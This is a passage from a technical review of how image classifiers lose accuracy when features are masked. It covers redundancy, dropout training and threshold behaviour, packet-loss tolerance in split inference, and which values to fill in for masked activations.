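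Correlated features can also partly replace one another. A new probe can use any correlation, positive or negative, by learning new weights, but an unchanged classifier benefits only if the features, multiplied by their existing weights, tend to favour the right class together. Features that detect different things can still do this. For example, if one feature responds to a dog's ears and another to its tail, each can make up for the loss of the other in the class score.

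Unused units do not protect accuracy against random masks. Suppose a layer has 100 units but the classifier uses only 20. A random mask of 50% removes about ten of those 20, just as it would if the layer contained only those 20, so the curve of accuracy against masked fraction is the same. With targeted masks, the effect depends on the order of removal. Masking the least important units first does not reduce accuracy until 80% of the layer is gone, whereas masking the most important first removes all the classifier's evidence once 20% is gone.

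Unused units can't explain why wide networks resisted random masks better in Casper and colleagues' experiments. Doubling a layer by adding unused units would leave the share of removable units unchanged, so their number would only double. For the number to more than double, the units the network uses must become more expendable, for example because more of them contribute to the same decision.

| Kind of redundancy | Random mask, unchanged classifier | Mask that removes similar units together, unchanged classifier | Random mask, new probe |
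|---|---|---|---|
| Copies with equal weights | Flatter curve | No benefit | Flatter curve |
| Copies with large opposing weights | Steeper curve | No benefit | Flatter curve |
| Correlated features whose contributions agree | Somewhat flatter curve | Little benefit | Flatter curve |
| Unused units | No benefit | No benefit | Benefit only if they carry information about the class |

Recent evidence on unused parts of a representation comes from models that match images with text. Such a model can classify an image without further training by comparing the image's embedding, its final list of features, with the embedding of each class name. *Your CLIP has 164 dimensions of noise* (2026) identifies directions in these embeddings that contain only noise. Removing them did not affect ImageNet accuracy, while removing the same number of random directions usually lowered it. The random removals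 greatly reduced the accuracy of CLIP ViT-L/14 but sometimes slightly improved that of SigLIP2 ViT-L/16.

These noise directions offer little protection against lost features. Each direction is generally a mixture of many features, so zeroing individual features removes part of the useful directions as well as the noisy ones. To benefit from the noise directions, an engineer would have to rotate the embedding before choosing what to discard.

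Redundancy can also take forms that no single pair of units reveals. Gutknecht, Rosas and colleagues (2025), in *Shannon observables*, define two averages for $n$ units $X_1,\dots,X_n$ that together carry information about a target $Y$, such as the class:

$$\bar r=\frac{\sum_i I(X_i;Y)}{I(X;Y)},\qquad \bar v=\frac{\sum_i I(X_i;Y\mid X_{-i})}{I(X;Y)}$$

Here $I(X;Y)$ is the information that all the units together give about the target, and $X_{-i}$ is all the units except unit $i$. The degree of redundancy, $\bar r$, is the average number of units that can each supply a given piece of this information alone. The degree of vulnerability, $\bar v$, is the average number of units whose individual loss would remove a given piece. Information that several units can each supply alone always survives the loss of one of them. Information can also survive such a loss when no unit supplies it alone,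 for example when any two of three units together supply it.

The averages describe what an ideal reader could recover, so they should be compared with the results from retrained probes. $\bar v$ covers only the loss of one unit at a time. For three-unit systems, the table compares the averages with the chance that the information survives a random mask, assuming the reader knows which units are missing.

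| How three units hold the information | $\bar r$ | $\bar v$ | Survives at $p = 0.1$ | At $p = 0.5$ | At $p = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each unit holds all of it | 3 | 0 | 99.9% | 87.5% | 27.1% |
| Any two units together hold it | 0 | 0 | 97.2% | 50% | 2.8% |
| One unit holds all of it | 1 | 1 | 90% | 50% | 10% |
| Only all three together hold it | 0 | 3 | 72.9% | 12.5% | 0.1% |

The first two systems keep the information when any one unit is lost, so removing units one at a time could not distinguish them. At a masked fraction of 0.9, the information survives about ten times as often in the first system as in the second, which does worse than a system that keeps everything in a single unit.

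## Training with dropout, and whether accuracy collapses at a threshold

Ordinary training fits a classifier's weights with every feature present, which is why redundancy alone often fails to protect the classifier when features are masked. Dropout fits the weights while random features are missing, so a network trained with it should lose accuracy more slowly under masks, at least up to the masked fraction used in training. It is less clear what happens beyond that fraction, including whether accuracy collapses at a definite threshold. The most detailed experiments used small fully connected networks that classify handwritten digits, and there is less evidence from convolutional networks.

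### Why dropout should flatten the curve

The effect is easiest to calculate for a single output trained with squared error. Suppose the output is a sum of contributions $c_i$, one per feature, and its target is $t$. Dropout keeps each feature with probability $q$ and divides the kept ones by $q$. Averaged over all masks, the squared error is

$$\Big(\sum_i c_i-t\Big)^2+\frac{p}{q}\sum_i c_i^2$$

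The first term is the error without masks, and the second is the variance that the masks add. Training can spread the unmasked output over more features, which shrinks the second term without changing that output. For a fixed total, the sum of squares is smallest when all contributions are equal, which is also when the ratio $R$ from the margin calculation is largest. Training under masks therefore acts directly on the quantity that determines the error rate under masks.

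For example, with an activation of 2, the squared contributions of the fragile pair of copies, whose weights are 5 and −4, add up to 164. Weights of 0.5 and 0.5 give the same output, but their squared contributions add up to only 2. At $p = 0.5$ the factor $p/q$ is 1, so dropout adds 164 to the average error of the first pair and 2 to that of the second. The factor rises from 0.11 at $p = 0.1$ to 9 at $p = 0.9$, so training favors spreading the output across copies much more strongly at higher dropout rates.

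Real classifiers have many layers and use a different loss, so the formula is only a guide to them. Batch normalization has a separate effect because the variance it stores during dropout training includes the mask noise. This variance fits best when the test masks the same share of features as training did, and fits less well at any other share, including zero.

### Enough copies for the training rate

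Morcos and colleagues argued that this protection should stop at the dropout rate used in training. A network with spare capacity can guard against dropout by copying the information in one unit to several others, but training only encourages the minimum number of copies needed to withstand the training dropout rate. A mask that removes a larger fraction of units can remove every copy of information the network needs.

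The argument alone does not imply that accuracy collapses suddenly, even if training adds copies until the probability of losing all of them at once is at most 1% and an experimenter then masks more units than dropout did.

| Dropout rate in training | Copies of each feature | All copies lost at a masked fraction of 0.5 | At 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2 | 25% | 49% |
| 0.2 | 3 | 13% | 34% |
| 0.3 | 4 | 6% | 24% |

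Under these assumptions, the network loses features gradually once the masked fraction exceeds the dropout rate used in training, and training with a higher dropout rate protects it clearly better at every masked fraction.

Morcos and colleagues tested the argument with fully connected networks trained on MNIST, using either true or completely shuffled labels, at dropout rates of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. As the dropout rate rose, the networks with shuffled labels took longer to train and reached worse solutions, so dropout does discourage memorization. The researchers then masked increasing fractions of the units and measured accuracy on the training images.

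Networks trained on true labels and networks trained on shuffled labels both lost very little accuracy up to the dropout rate used in training. Just past that rate, accuracy began to fall in the networks with shuffled labels, as the argument implies. The networks with true labels were much more robust past that point, and their robustness differed little between training dropout rates of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3.

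The experiment supports the argument for networks that memorize, but not for networks that learn a real pattern. If the number of copies limited the true-label networks, those trained at 0.3 should have been sturdier than those trained at 0.1. Classifying digits is easy, and many different strokes count as evidence for the same digit, so these networks may have had enough agreeing features even without dropout. Testing this would require a network trained without dropout, which the comparison did not include.

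Morcos and colleagues also found that batch normalization, which does not mask features, makes convolutional networks more robust to masking. They trained four networks with batch normalization and four without on CIFAR-10, then masked feature maps in ten random orders per network. The networks with batch normalization consistently kept substantially more of their accuracy.

This is surprising because masking makes the stored means and variances wrong. In these networks, batch normalization must have improved the trained features enough to outweigh the harm from the outdated statistics. Morcos and colleagues found a possible reason. Many feature maps responded mainly to one class in networks trained without batch normalization, but the maps were much less selective in networks trained with it, and each carried more information about the class of the image. If more maps contribute to each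 decision, losing any one of them should reduce accuracy less, although the experiment did not test this separately.

### Three regimes in digit networks

Pan, Aggarwal and Pixley (2026), in *Pruning-induced phases in fully-connected neural networks*, varied dropout independently in training and evaluation to find out whether a network breaks down gradually or at a sharp threshold. They trained fully connected networks on MNIST, with two to five hidden layers of 50 to 200 units. They applied dropout to every hidden layer and drew a fresh mask for each forward pass. They also rescaled the surviving activations in both training and evaluation, so smaller sums alone could not explain a breakdown.

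For each combination of rates, they averaged the results over 20 training runs, with 100 forward passes under random masks for each trained network. They also repeated the training with 10,000 to 60,000 images, in steps of 10,000. They used a tenth of the images to decide when to stop training. Their main measure was the cross-entropy loss on the test images, the average of $-\log$ of the probability that the network gives to the right class.

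The loss scaled roughly as $N^{\alpha}$, where $N$ is the number of training images. Pan and colleagues defined three regimes by the sign of $\alpha$ and named them by analogy with a healthy brain, a brain that has lost its abilities, and a brain that never developed them.

| Regime | Dropout rate in training | Dropout rate in evaluation | Test loss as training data grow | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
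| Eumentia | Low or moderate | Below a critical value | Falls | High |
| Dementia | Low | High | Rises | Drops towards 10%, the chance level |
| Amentia | High | Any | Stays level | Low |

When 70% of the units are masked in evaluation, the dropout rate used in training determines which of the three regimes a network is in. Below a rate of about 0.25, more training data makes its loss worse. Between about 0.25 and 0.7, more data helps. Above 0.7, training fails and the amount of data hardly matters.

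The proposed threshold between eumentia and dementia is the critical evaluation rate. At this rate, the loss is the same whatever the amount of training data, so the loss curves for different amounts cross. The estimated critical rate is 0.60 for a training rate of 0.1, 0.73 for 0.2 and 0.77 for 0.3. All three estimates are far above the training rate, which agrees with the robustness of the true-label networks in the experiment by Morcos and colleagues. Unlike that experiment, this one shows a clear benefit from higher training rates, though it uses a different measure.

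Pan and colleagues found all three regimes at every width and depth they tested, but the boundaries between the regimes moved. As the networks became deeper, the boundary between eumentia and dementia seemed to settle at a fixed position. The researchers could not confirm this in much deeper networks, which are hard to train without residual connections.

### How sharp the threshold is

A threshold in the loss does not imply a threshold in accuracy, because the loss also depends on the network's confidence. Suppose a masked network labels 80% of the test images correctly. If it gives the right class a probability of 0.8 on those images and 0.1 on the others, its average loss is 0.64. If the probabilities are 0.99 and 0.01, the loss is 0.93 and the accuracy is still 80%. More training data could raise the loss of a heavily masked network by making it more confident in both its right and wrong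 answers.

The accuracy measurements fit this reading. Pan and colleagues found that in the dementia regime, accuracy hardly changed with more training data, even though the loss rose. Accuracy fell from nearly 100% to 10% as the evaluation rate increased, but too gradually to show where a critical rate might lie. An evaluation rate of 0.60 is therefore where extra data stop reducing the loss, not where the network stops recognizing digits, and $p_{90}$ cannot be inferred from it with any certainty.

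The evidence for a true phase transition, even in the loss, is weak. In physics, a transition becomes sharp only in an infinitely large system, and smaller systems show a blurred version of it. Physicists test for one by checking whether results from systems of different sizes all follow a single curve after a suitable change of scale. Here the number of training images $N$ stands in for the size of the system, and the test is whether

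$$\text{loss}=f\big((p_{\text{eval}}-p_c)\,s(N)\big)$$

for some function $f$ and critical rate $p_c$. The factor $s(N)$ says how quickly the transition sharpens as $N$ grows. In a conventional transition it is $N^{1/\nu}$. Pan and colleagues preferred $(\log N)^{1/\sigma}$, which is the form for a Berezinskii–Kosterlitz–Thouless (BKT) transition, a kind known from thin films and flat magnets. They fitted both.

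| Training rate | Critical rate, BKT-like fit | Reduced chi-squared | Critical rate, conventional fit | Reduced chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.60 ± 0.02 | 26.6 | 0.61 ± 0.02 | 27.4 |
| 0.2 | 0.73 ± 0.04 | 115 | 0.73 ± 0.04 | 114 |
| 0.3 | 0.77 ± 0.04 | 184 | 0.77 ± 0.04 | 185 |
| 0.4 | 0.81 ± 0.04 | 106 | 0.81 ± 0.04 | 106 |
| 0.5 | 0.83 ± 0.03 | 188 | 0.82 ± 0.03 | 181 |

Reduced chi-squared compares the scatter around the common curve with the measurement error, and a good fit gives a value near 1. A value of 26.6 means the points typically miss the curve by about five standard errors, and a value of 184 means they miss it by nearly 14 standard errors. Pan and colleagues attribute the worse fits at higher training rates to the critical rate moving close to 1, which leaves little room for measurements beyond it. Their error ranges cover all settings with a chi-squared within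 30% of the best, so they are not ordinary confidence intervals.

Another check suggests that the critical rates are uncertain by several percentage points. At an evaluation rate of 0.7, the loss curves cross at a training rate of about 0.25. Linear interpolation between the fitted critical rates for training rates of 0.1 and 0.2 would put the crossing at about 0.18.

The fits don't distinguish the two kinds of transition either. Pan and colleagues write that the BKT-like form fits better on average, but the five values in the table average 124 for that form and 123 for the conventional one. The largest training set is only six times the size of the smallest, and over that range both versions of $s(N)$ grow by 25% with the exponents fitted at a training rate of 0.1 ($\sigma = 0.8$ and $\nu = 8.1$). The fitted $\sigma$ is also well above the standard BKT value of 0.5.

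Under both forms, the threshold sharpens very slowly as the number of images grows. Making the transition half as wide as it is with 60,000 images would take about 16 million images under the conventional form and about 200 million under the BKT-like one, if either held that far. In any realistic digit classifier, accuracy therefore breaks down gradually, whether or not the transition becomes abrupt in the limit of infinite data.

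The exact numbers are unlikely to carry over to convolutional networks. Pan and colleagues masked every hidden layer at once, whereas most experiments on convolutional networks mask one layer or a few. Pan and colleagues' networks also had no feature maps, batch normalization or residual connections, and they classified handwritten digits, which are much easier than photographs. The paper proposes testing other architectures and tasks next. The general pattern may still carry over, with moderate dropout in training protecting a network against masking at rates well above the one used in training, and very high dropout preventing it from learning.

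### Convolutional networks trained for packet loss

Research on split inference provides some direct evidence from convolutional networks, because lost packets and dropout remove activations in the same way. Itahara, Nishio and colleagues (2021), in *Communication-oriented Model Fine-tuning for Packet-loss Resilient Distributed Inference*, used a network modelled on VGG16 to classify CIFAR-10. A device runs the first convolutional block and sends 16,384 activations to a server. The device shuffles the activations before filling the packets, so a lost packet removes scattered activations instead of a whole region. The server replaces the missing activations with zeros and rescales the rest.

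Itahara and colleagues fine-tuned the network with dropout at the point where it splits, then tested it at packet-loss rates from 0 to 0.9, averaging the results over ten training runs.

| Dropout rate in fine-tuning | Fall in accuracy at about 70% packet loss |
|---|---|
| None | More than 10% |
| 0.2 | 5.7% |
| 0.5 | 3.8% |

The network tuned at a dropout rate of 0.2 was tested with 70% of its features masked, 3.5 times the training rate, and its accuracy fell only modestly. So a convolutional network trained on true labels does not necessarily become fragile soon after masking exceeds the training rate. Training with the higher dropout rate still helped, as it did in the digit networks of Pan and colleagues.

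The mask was also easy to tolerate, since it removed scattered elements from a single early layer. The experiment did not cover removing whole feature maps or applying masks in several layers.

The protection depends heavily on activations that partly duplicate each other. To save bandwidth, Itahara and colleagues compressed the activations from about 65 kilobytes to 4 by sending only their principal components. At 50% packet loss, accuracy then fell by 34.6% without dropout tuning and by 7.0% with it. The first few components hold most of the information, so losing one of them lowers accuracy a lot. When they instead compressed the activations by storing each one less precisely, which keeps the information spread out, accuracy under packet loss stayed about the same as without compression.

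Training a network to tolerate packet loss could lower its accuracy when no packets are lost. *Packet-Loss-Tolerant Split Inference for Delay-Sensitive Deep Learning in Lossy Wireless Networks* (2021) recommends choosing the dropout rate with this trade-off in mind. On CIFAR-10, dropout rates of 0.5 or below did not reduce accuracy when no packets were lost. Itahara and colleagues found that the tuned network was about 1% more accurate than the untuned one over a reliable connection, which they attribute to dropout's usual effect of reducing overfitting.

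Okada and Nishio dealt with a harder case, in which the user can't change either half of the network. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, froze it, and inserted an adapter between the device's half and the server's half. The adapter is a small network of three convolutional layers that runs on the device. It takes the activations $z$, computes a correction $S(z)$, and sends $z + S(z)$ to the server. They trained only the adapter, zeroing each sent element with a probability of 0, 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75. In the test, they zeroed elements in the same way.

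Okada and Nishio tested packet loss on five of the ten CIFAR-10 classes: airplanes, cars, birds, cats and deer. Without packet loss, the original network scored 88.1% on these classes and the network with an adapter scored 93.8%. At 75% loss, the adapted network scored over 90%. The original network's accuracy fell steadily as the loss rate rose, and collapsed at loss rates above about 50%. Okada and Nishio published the accuracies at 25% and 50% loss only as a plot. They also trained adapters for CIFAR-100, but only without packet loss. These raised accuracy on a small subset of classes from 66.9% to 90.2%.

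The high accuracy at 75% loss has at least three possible causes, and the experiment doesn't separate them. The adapter specialized in five classes, which alone raised accuracy by almost six points. It may also have learned to compensate for the missing rescaling, which left the average activation at 75% loss at a quarter of its normal size. An adapter with $S(z) = 3z$ would send $4z$ and restore the average exactly, but an engineer could apply the same scaling without any training.

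Okada and Nishio favour the third explanation, that the adapter learned to spread information more widely. They compared one of the 128 channels across models trained at different loss rates, and found that its activity covered more of the image at higher rates. This is suggestive, but they compared only one channel, and only visually. Because they used a different model for each loss rate, the results also do not show how one network's accuracy changes with the loss rate.

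It is also unclear how much better the adapter is than retraining the device's half of the network. *SALT* (Okada and Nishio, 2025), the first version of the work, reports that retrained and fine-tuned networks kept relatively high accuracy even under severe loss, but the 2026 article reports that their performance deteriorated significantly. Both refer to tests on CIFAR-10 at loss rates up to 75%.

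In very large residual networks, dropout may act as random masking of the weight updates rather than as protection against missing features. In *Dropout and Random Gradient Masking Are Asymptotically Equivalent in Large ResNets*, Maass and Chizat (2026) proved that, in the limit of very deep and wide ResNets, ordinary dropout gives the same training results as leaving all activations in place and randomly masking only the weight updates. In their model, with $L$ blocks of $M$ hidden units each, a single unit supplies about $1/(LM)$ of what the blocks add to the signal. The noise from independent masks then shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{LM}$, so dropping units barely changes what later layers receive.

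If that holds in practice, dropout inside the blocks of a huge ResNet doesn't push the network to make copies, because the masks do no damage that copies could prevent. Such a network should tolerate random masking of the hidden units inside its blocks, with rescaling, however it was trained. But the theorem assumes a fixed dropout rate, a fixed amount of training and smoother blocks than standard ones. It also covers only those hidden units, whereas a lost packet would remove activations that the shortcuts carry past the blocks.

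### What redundancy costs, and very large dropout

If dropout makes a network store the same information in several units, less room should remain for other information. In *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) found signs of this in small fully connected networks. These networks had to compute whether certain groups of four bits contain an odd or even number of ones, rather than classify images.

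They first used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits a layer's activations into separate features, only a few of which are active at a time. They then computed each feature's share $p_i$ of the total activity, and from these shares the number of effective features:

$$F=e^{H},\qquad H=-\sum_i p_i\log p_i$$

Four equally active features give $F = 4$. If one of the four accounts for 97% of the activity and the others for 1% each, $F$ is about 1.2.

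As the dropout rate in training rose from 0 to 0.9, the number of effective features fell by up to 50%. The drop was sharp in narrow networks and milder in wide ones, which fits the idea that copies of a feature compete with other features for space. Bereska and colleagues offer this explanation as a hypothesis and call the experiment exploratory. Accuracy fell along with the number of features, so the networks may have failed to learn some of the missing features under heavy dropout.

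Nanda and colleagues found that dropout had almost no effect on the redundancy they measured in ImageNet networks. However, they measured it with new probes rather than the network's own classifier, so dropout could still change how evenly that classifier uses the network's units.

In *Fine-tuning with Very Large Dropout*, Zhang and Bottou (2024) used dropout to try to make a network use more features. In ordinary training, a network tends not to use a feature if the ones it already uses make it unnecessary, even though that feature might be useful for other kinds of pictures. With 90% of the units masked, the usual features are often missing, so training encourages the network to use the others too.

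Zhang and Bottou started from a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet and fine-tuned it on four small collections of images. They applied 90% dropout to the 2,048 units of its penultimate layer, which left about 205 units at each step. Each collection has four parts that show the same classes in different ways, for example as sketches and as photographs. They fine-tuned on three parts and tested on the fourth with all the features present, because their goal was accuracy on a kind of image not used in fine-tuning. The results therefore don't measure robustness to masking.

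On the shifted images, very large dropout gave higher accuracy than averaging either the predictions or the weights of many networks. On two of the four collections, even the worst result with very large dropout was well above the best result from averaging predictions. On new images like those used for fine-tuning, averaging predictions was more accurate than very large dropout.

The best dropout rate depended on how much the network still had to learn.

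| Training | Number of images | Best dropout rate for shifted images |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on VLCS or PACS | About 10,000 | 90% to 95% |
| Fine-tuning on Office-Home or Terra Incognita | 15,000 to 25,000 | About 90% |
| Fine-tuning on DomainNet | 586,000 | About 50% |
| Training from scratch on VLCS | About 10,000 | About zero |

Zhang and Bottou explain the pattern by the difference between using features and creating them. Fine-tuning on a small dataset mostly changes how the network combines features it already has. This is nearly a linear problem, in which dropout acts much like a mild penalty on large weights, even at 90%. A network trained from scratch has to build new features through many nonlinear layers, and the noise from 90% dropout can stop them from forming. The failure of Pan and colleagues' digit networks when trained at high dropout rates fits this explanation.

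It also removes the apparent conflict with Bereska and colleagues' result. They trained, from scratch, small networks in which copies and new features compete for the same few units. Zhang and Bottou used a large network whose features already existed, and dropout only changed which of those features the classifier relied on.

If fine-tuning cannot create features, its success should depend on the features learned in pre-training. Zhang and Bottou tested this with a second ResNet50, pre-trained on the same ImageNet pictures but with much less data augmentation. Even when fine-tuned with large dropout, weight averaging and a higher learning rate in the last layer, the second network barely matched the first network with plain fine-tuning on three of the four datasets.

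## What to put in place of a masked feature

When a masked feature is set to zero, later layers process the zero like any other activation. Zeroing therefore removes information and can also add false information. Other fill values often reduce accuracy less at the same masked fraction, but experiments have produced conflicting results about which is best.

### The candidates

In a layer whose feature maps have $H$ rows and $W$ columns, $z_{ijk}$ is the activation at row $i$ and column $j$ of channel $k$. The table gives five ways to replace $z_{ijk}$ when it is masked.

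| Fill value | Formula | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | $0$ | Nothing |
| Channel's mean for the current image | $\bar z_k=\frac{1}{HW}\sum_{i,j}z_{ijk}$ | One extra number per channel for every image |
| Mean over a dataset | $\mu_{ijk}=\frac1N\sum_n z^{(n)}_{ijk}$ | Stored means, computed once |
| Hybrid of the two means | $\mu_{ijk}+(\bar z_k-\bar\mu_k)$ | Both of the above |
| Constant that minimises the loss | $\arg\min_c\frac1N\sum_n L_n(c)$ | An optimisation over a dataset |

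Here $z^{(n)}$ is the activation for image $n$ of $N$, and $L_n(c)$ is the loss on image $n$ when the feature is set to $c$. Some experimenters also average the dataset mean $\mu_{ijk}$ over all positions in the channel, which leaves one constant per channel, $\bar\mu_k$.

The hybrid keeps a channel's usual spatial pattern but shifts it to match the channel's mean for the current image. If the dataset means at three positions are 1, 2 and 3, and the channel's mean for the current image is 5, the hybrid fills in 4, 5 and 6.

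The current image's mean and the hybrid both depend on the image, so they are not masks in the strict sense. They are available only if something, such as the phone in split inference, computed the mean before the features went missing.

### Why the mean is a natural guess

For a feature with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$ over a dataset, the expected squared error of a constant $c$ is

$$E[(z-c)^2]=\sigma^2+(\mu-c)^2$$

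Replacing a feature with a constant $c$ gives an expected squared error of $\sigma^2 + (\mu - c)^2$, where $\mu$ is the feature's mean and $\sigma$ is its standard deviation. Only the second term depends on $c$, and it is zero only at $c=\mu$, so the mean gives the smallest error. Using zero instead adds $\mu^2$. For a feature with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, the expected squared error is 5 with zero and 1 with the mean.

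Under random masks, the variance a feature adds to the margin is proportional to its expected squared error, so mean filling would also cut this feature's contribution to that variance by a factor of five. Mean filling keeps the average input to the next layer at its normal value, which removes the normalization shift. An experimenter who fills with the mean should therefore not also multiply the surviving features by $1/q$, because that would raise the average to $(1+p)\mu$, or one and a half times its normal value when half the features are masked.

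Replacing a masked feature with its dataset mean adds no computation at run time if the mask is fixed. *Detecting Dead Weights and Units in Neural Networks* (2018) describes how to remove a unit and add its mean, multiplied by the outgoing weight, to the next layer's bias. If the unit has a mean of 2 and an outgoing weight of 0.5, adding 1 to the bias has the same effect as filling in the mean.

The mean also depends on where in the layer the experimenter takes it. Suppose a unit's input to the ReLU is −4 on half the images and 4 on the rest. The mean before the ReLU is 0, which the ReLU leaves at 0, but the mean after the ReLU is 2. *Detecting Dead Weights and Units in Neural Networks* inserts the mean before the nonlinearity because that was easier to program, so its "mean replacement" can give the next layer a different value than mean filling after the ReLU.

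### Why the smallest error need not give the highest accuracy

Suppose a classifier has ten equally common classes and one feature per class, which is 10 on images of that class and 0 on all others. Each feature then has a mean of 1. Replacing a masked feature with its mean instead of zero lowers the expected squared error from 10 to 9.

| What the next layer does | Accuracy with zeros | Accuracy with means |
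|---|---|---|
| Picks the class with the largest feature | 55% | 60% |
| Gives one vote to every class whose feature exceeds 0.5 | 55% | 18% |

If the next layer compares feature values, an unmasked feature with a value of 10 outweighs the filled-in 1s, and when no unmasked feature responds, the 1s help by narrowing the choice to the five masked classes. If the next layer instead applies a threshold, each filled-in 1 counts as full evidence for its class on every image.

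Li and Janson (2024) state in *Optimal ablation for interpretability* that the mean is the constant that changes the network's output least, measured by squared error, if the rest of the network is linear in the masked feature. In a strongly nonlinear network, the mean can be an arbitrarily bad choice. As with the worst-case guarantees, the size of the change in output doesn't determine whether the label changes.

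### Filling gaps in ResNet-34

Ulhaq made the most direct comparison of fill values in a convolutional classifier, testing all the candidates in the first table except the loss-minimising constant. The features came from the 28 × 28 × 128 layer of ResNet-34 discussed earlier. This layer is the output of a residual addition, so a missing value there affects both the block's contribution and the shortcut. Each point on the accuracy curves used 16,384 ImageNet images covering all 1,000 classes. Ulhaq ran the comparison once with random single elements missing and once with whole channels missing.

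Zero filling was the worst strategy, and its curve fell quickly. Ulhaq expected it to do even worse in layers whose activations are not centred near zero. Simple mean filling kept the losses small while little was missing:

| Share of the layer missing | Fall in top-1 accuracy with simple filling |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.2 percentage points |
| 10% | 2 points |
| 20% | 5 points |

On 16,384 images, 0.2 points is about 33 images. The similarity between missing elements and missing channels held for every strategy.

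The dataset mean gave higher accuracy than the channel's mean for the current image. It is also more convenient because the phone has nothing extra to send, although sending the current means would add only 128 numbers for a layer of 100,352. Ulhaq suggests that means from more closely related data, such as the previous frames of a video, should work even better.

In this layer, the hybrid gave no better labels than the dataset mean at low loss rates and only marginally better ones at high loss rates, even though its squared error is always smaller when a whole channel is missing. Let $d$ be the difference between the true activation and the dataset mean at each position of the channel. The dataset mean has an average squared error of $\overline{d^2}$, while the hybrid first removes the average difference and so has an error of $\overline{d^2}-\bar d^{\,2}$.

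### A network in which zero did less damage

Morcos and colleagues found the opposite ranking. They masked growing numbers of feature maps in convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, replacing them with either zeros or dataset means computed separately for every position in a map. Zeros reduced accuracy significantly less, so they used zeros in all their other masking experiments.

The normalization shift makes this result harder to explain. These networks used batch normalization, so if the shift were the main cause of the accuracy loss, replacing masked features with their mean should have preserved the most accuracy.

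One plausible explanation is the kind of activation. After a ReLU, zero is often the most common value, and it indicates that a pattern is absent. Replacing a rarely active feature with its mean gives later layers a weak positive response that they seldom receive otherwise, and repeats it on every image, much like the false votes in the ten-class example. Ulhaq's layer outputs a sum centred near zero, so a channel's mean is likely to be a typical value. This remains a hypothesis, and it is weaker because Morcos and colleagues also found that batch normalization makes feature maps less selective, which should make rarely active maps less common.

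The shape of the mask is a less likely reason. Morcos and colleagues removed whole feature maps, but Ulhaq also tested whole channels, and zero was still the worst fill. Zero might still work better than other fills when the mask is fixed but not when it is fresh, because a badly chosen constant in a fixed mask shifts every image in the same direction. None of these experiments tests that explanation.

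The number of masked layers could matter too. In their main CIFAR-10 experiments, Morcos and colleagues masked the last three layers together. If they did the same in this comparison, the means used for the later layers came from an intact network, even though masking the earlier layers had already changed the activations reaching them. The data sets also differ, with ten classes in one and 1,000 in the other. To separate these explanations, an experimenter would need to vary the layer, the mask and the fill value one at a time in a single network.

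Evidence from language models gives some indirect support for the idea that the layer's means matter. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compares the damage from zero and mean filling across several models. The two kinds of damage had a correlation of 0.988 to 0.999 in five model families with average activations very close to zero, but only 0.541 in GPT-2, where average activations are often far from zero. This shows where the choice of fill makes a difference, but not which fill is better for an image classifier.

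### Mean filling in newer vision models

Berisha, Mehnert and Condurache (2025), in *Variance-Based Pruning for Accelerating and Compressing Trained Networks*, ran a large-scale comparison on DeiT-Base, a vision transformer with an ImageNet accuracy of 81.73%. They removed the half of the hidden units in the network's fully connected blocks whose activations vary least from image to image. The table shows accuracy immediately after removal, before any retraining.

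| Units removed | Contribution of removed units | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest variance | Deleted, equivalent to zero | 26.04% |
| Lowest variance | Mean added to the next bias | 66.40% |
| Chosen without the variance criterion | Mean added to the next bias | 55.19% |

Mean filling was better by 40 percentage points. The choice of units favours the mean, because the masked units had low variance and so stayed close to their averages. Those averages may still be far from zero, in which case deleting the units removes a nearly constant term that the next layer relies on. The result agrees with Ulhaq's ranking but is weaker evidence about random masks, which also remove units with high variance.

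Berisha and colleagues also applied the method to ConvNeXt, whose blocks contain similar fully connected layers. Replacing half of the hidden units in these layers with their means reduced accuracy from 82.90% to 16.80% in the smallest version, from 84.57% to 30.92% in the middle one and from 85.51% to 57.10% in the largest. These losses are far greater than in the earlier ConvNeXt-Base experiment, where a new probe lost little accuracy without half the final channels. Here, units were replaced throughout the network and the classifier was left unchanged. Berisha and colleagues attribute ConvNeXt's larger losses, compared with transformers, to the large share of its capacity in these layers.

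*Causal Mechanism Reduction* (Asiaee, 2026) used mean values to replace channels removed from the final 64 averaged channels of ResNet-56, a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-100. The method first removed the channels whose variation least affected the class scores.

| Channels removed | Accuracy with mean filling |
|---|---|
| 25% | 67.0% |
| 50% | 53.4% |
| 75% | 28.4% |

These channels feed directly into the linear layer that computes the scores, so the mean is the constant that keeps each score closest to its original value, again by squared error. Accuracy still fell steeply, because a constant preserves the average of the missing features but not their differences between images.

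### Constants chosen to minimise the loss

Li and Janson distinguish two ways a fill value can do harm. *Deletion* is the loss of the feature's information about the image. *Spoofing* is the false information the fill value adds by making the image resemble a different one or by conflicting with the remaining features. Every constant deletes the same information, so any difference between two constants comes from spoofing.

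Their optimal constant for a component is

$$c^*=\arg\min_c\;E\big[L(f(X;c),\,f(X))\big]$$

where $f(X)$ is the intact network's output for a random input $X$, and $f(X;c)$ is its output with the component set to $c$. The loss measures how far the second output is from the first. No other fill that is independent of the input can have a lower expected loss, even if it is random. The expected loss of a random fill is an average of the losses of individual constants, and an average cannot be lower than the smallest of them.

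There is no general formula for the optimal constant $c^*$, so Li and Janson started from the mean and improved it by gradient descent. They removed attention heads and blocks from GPT-2 one at a time and tested it on completing sentences with the right name. For the median component, the optimal constant did 33% as much damage as the mean and 11% as much as zero. These components belong to a language model, so the ratios are weak evidence about convolutional features. The constant is also guaranteed to be optimal only for the loss, so it may not give the highest accuracy.

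Asiaee gives a formula for an approximate version, with loss measured against the true labels. For image $s$, let $a_s$ be the unit's activation, $g_s$ the slope of the loss with respect to it, and $h_s$ the curvature. Replacing $a_s$ with $c$ changes the loss by about

$$g_s(c-a_s)+\tfrac12h_s(c-a_s)^2$$

Adding this up over all images and setting the derivative to zero gives

$$c^*=\frac{\sum_s h_s a_s-\sum_s g_s}{\sum_s h_s}$$

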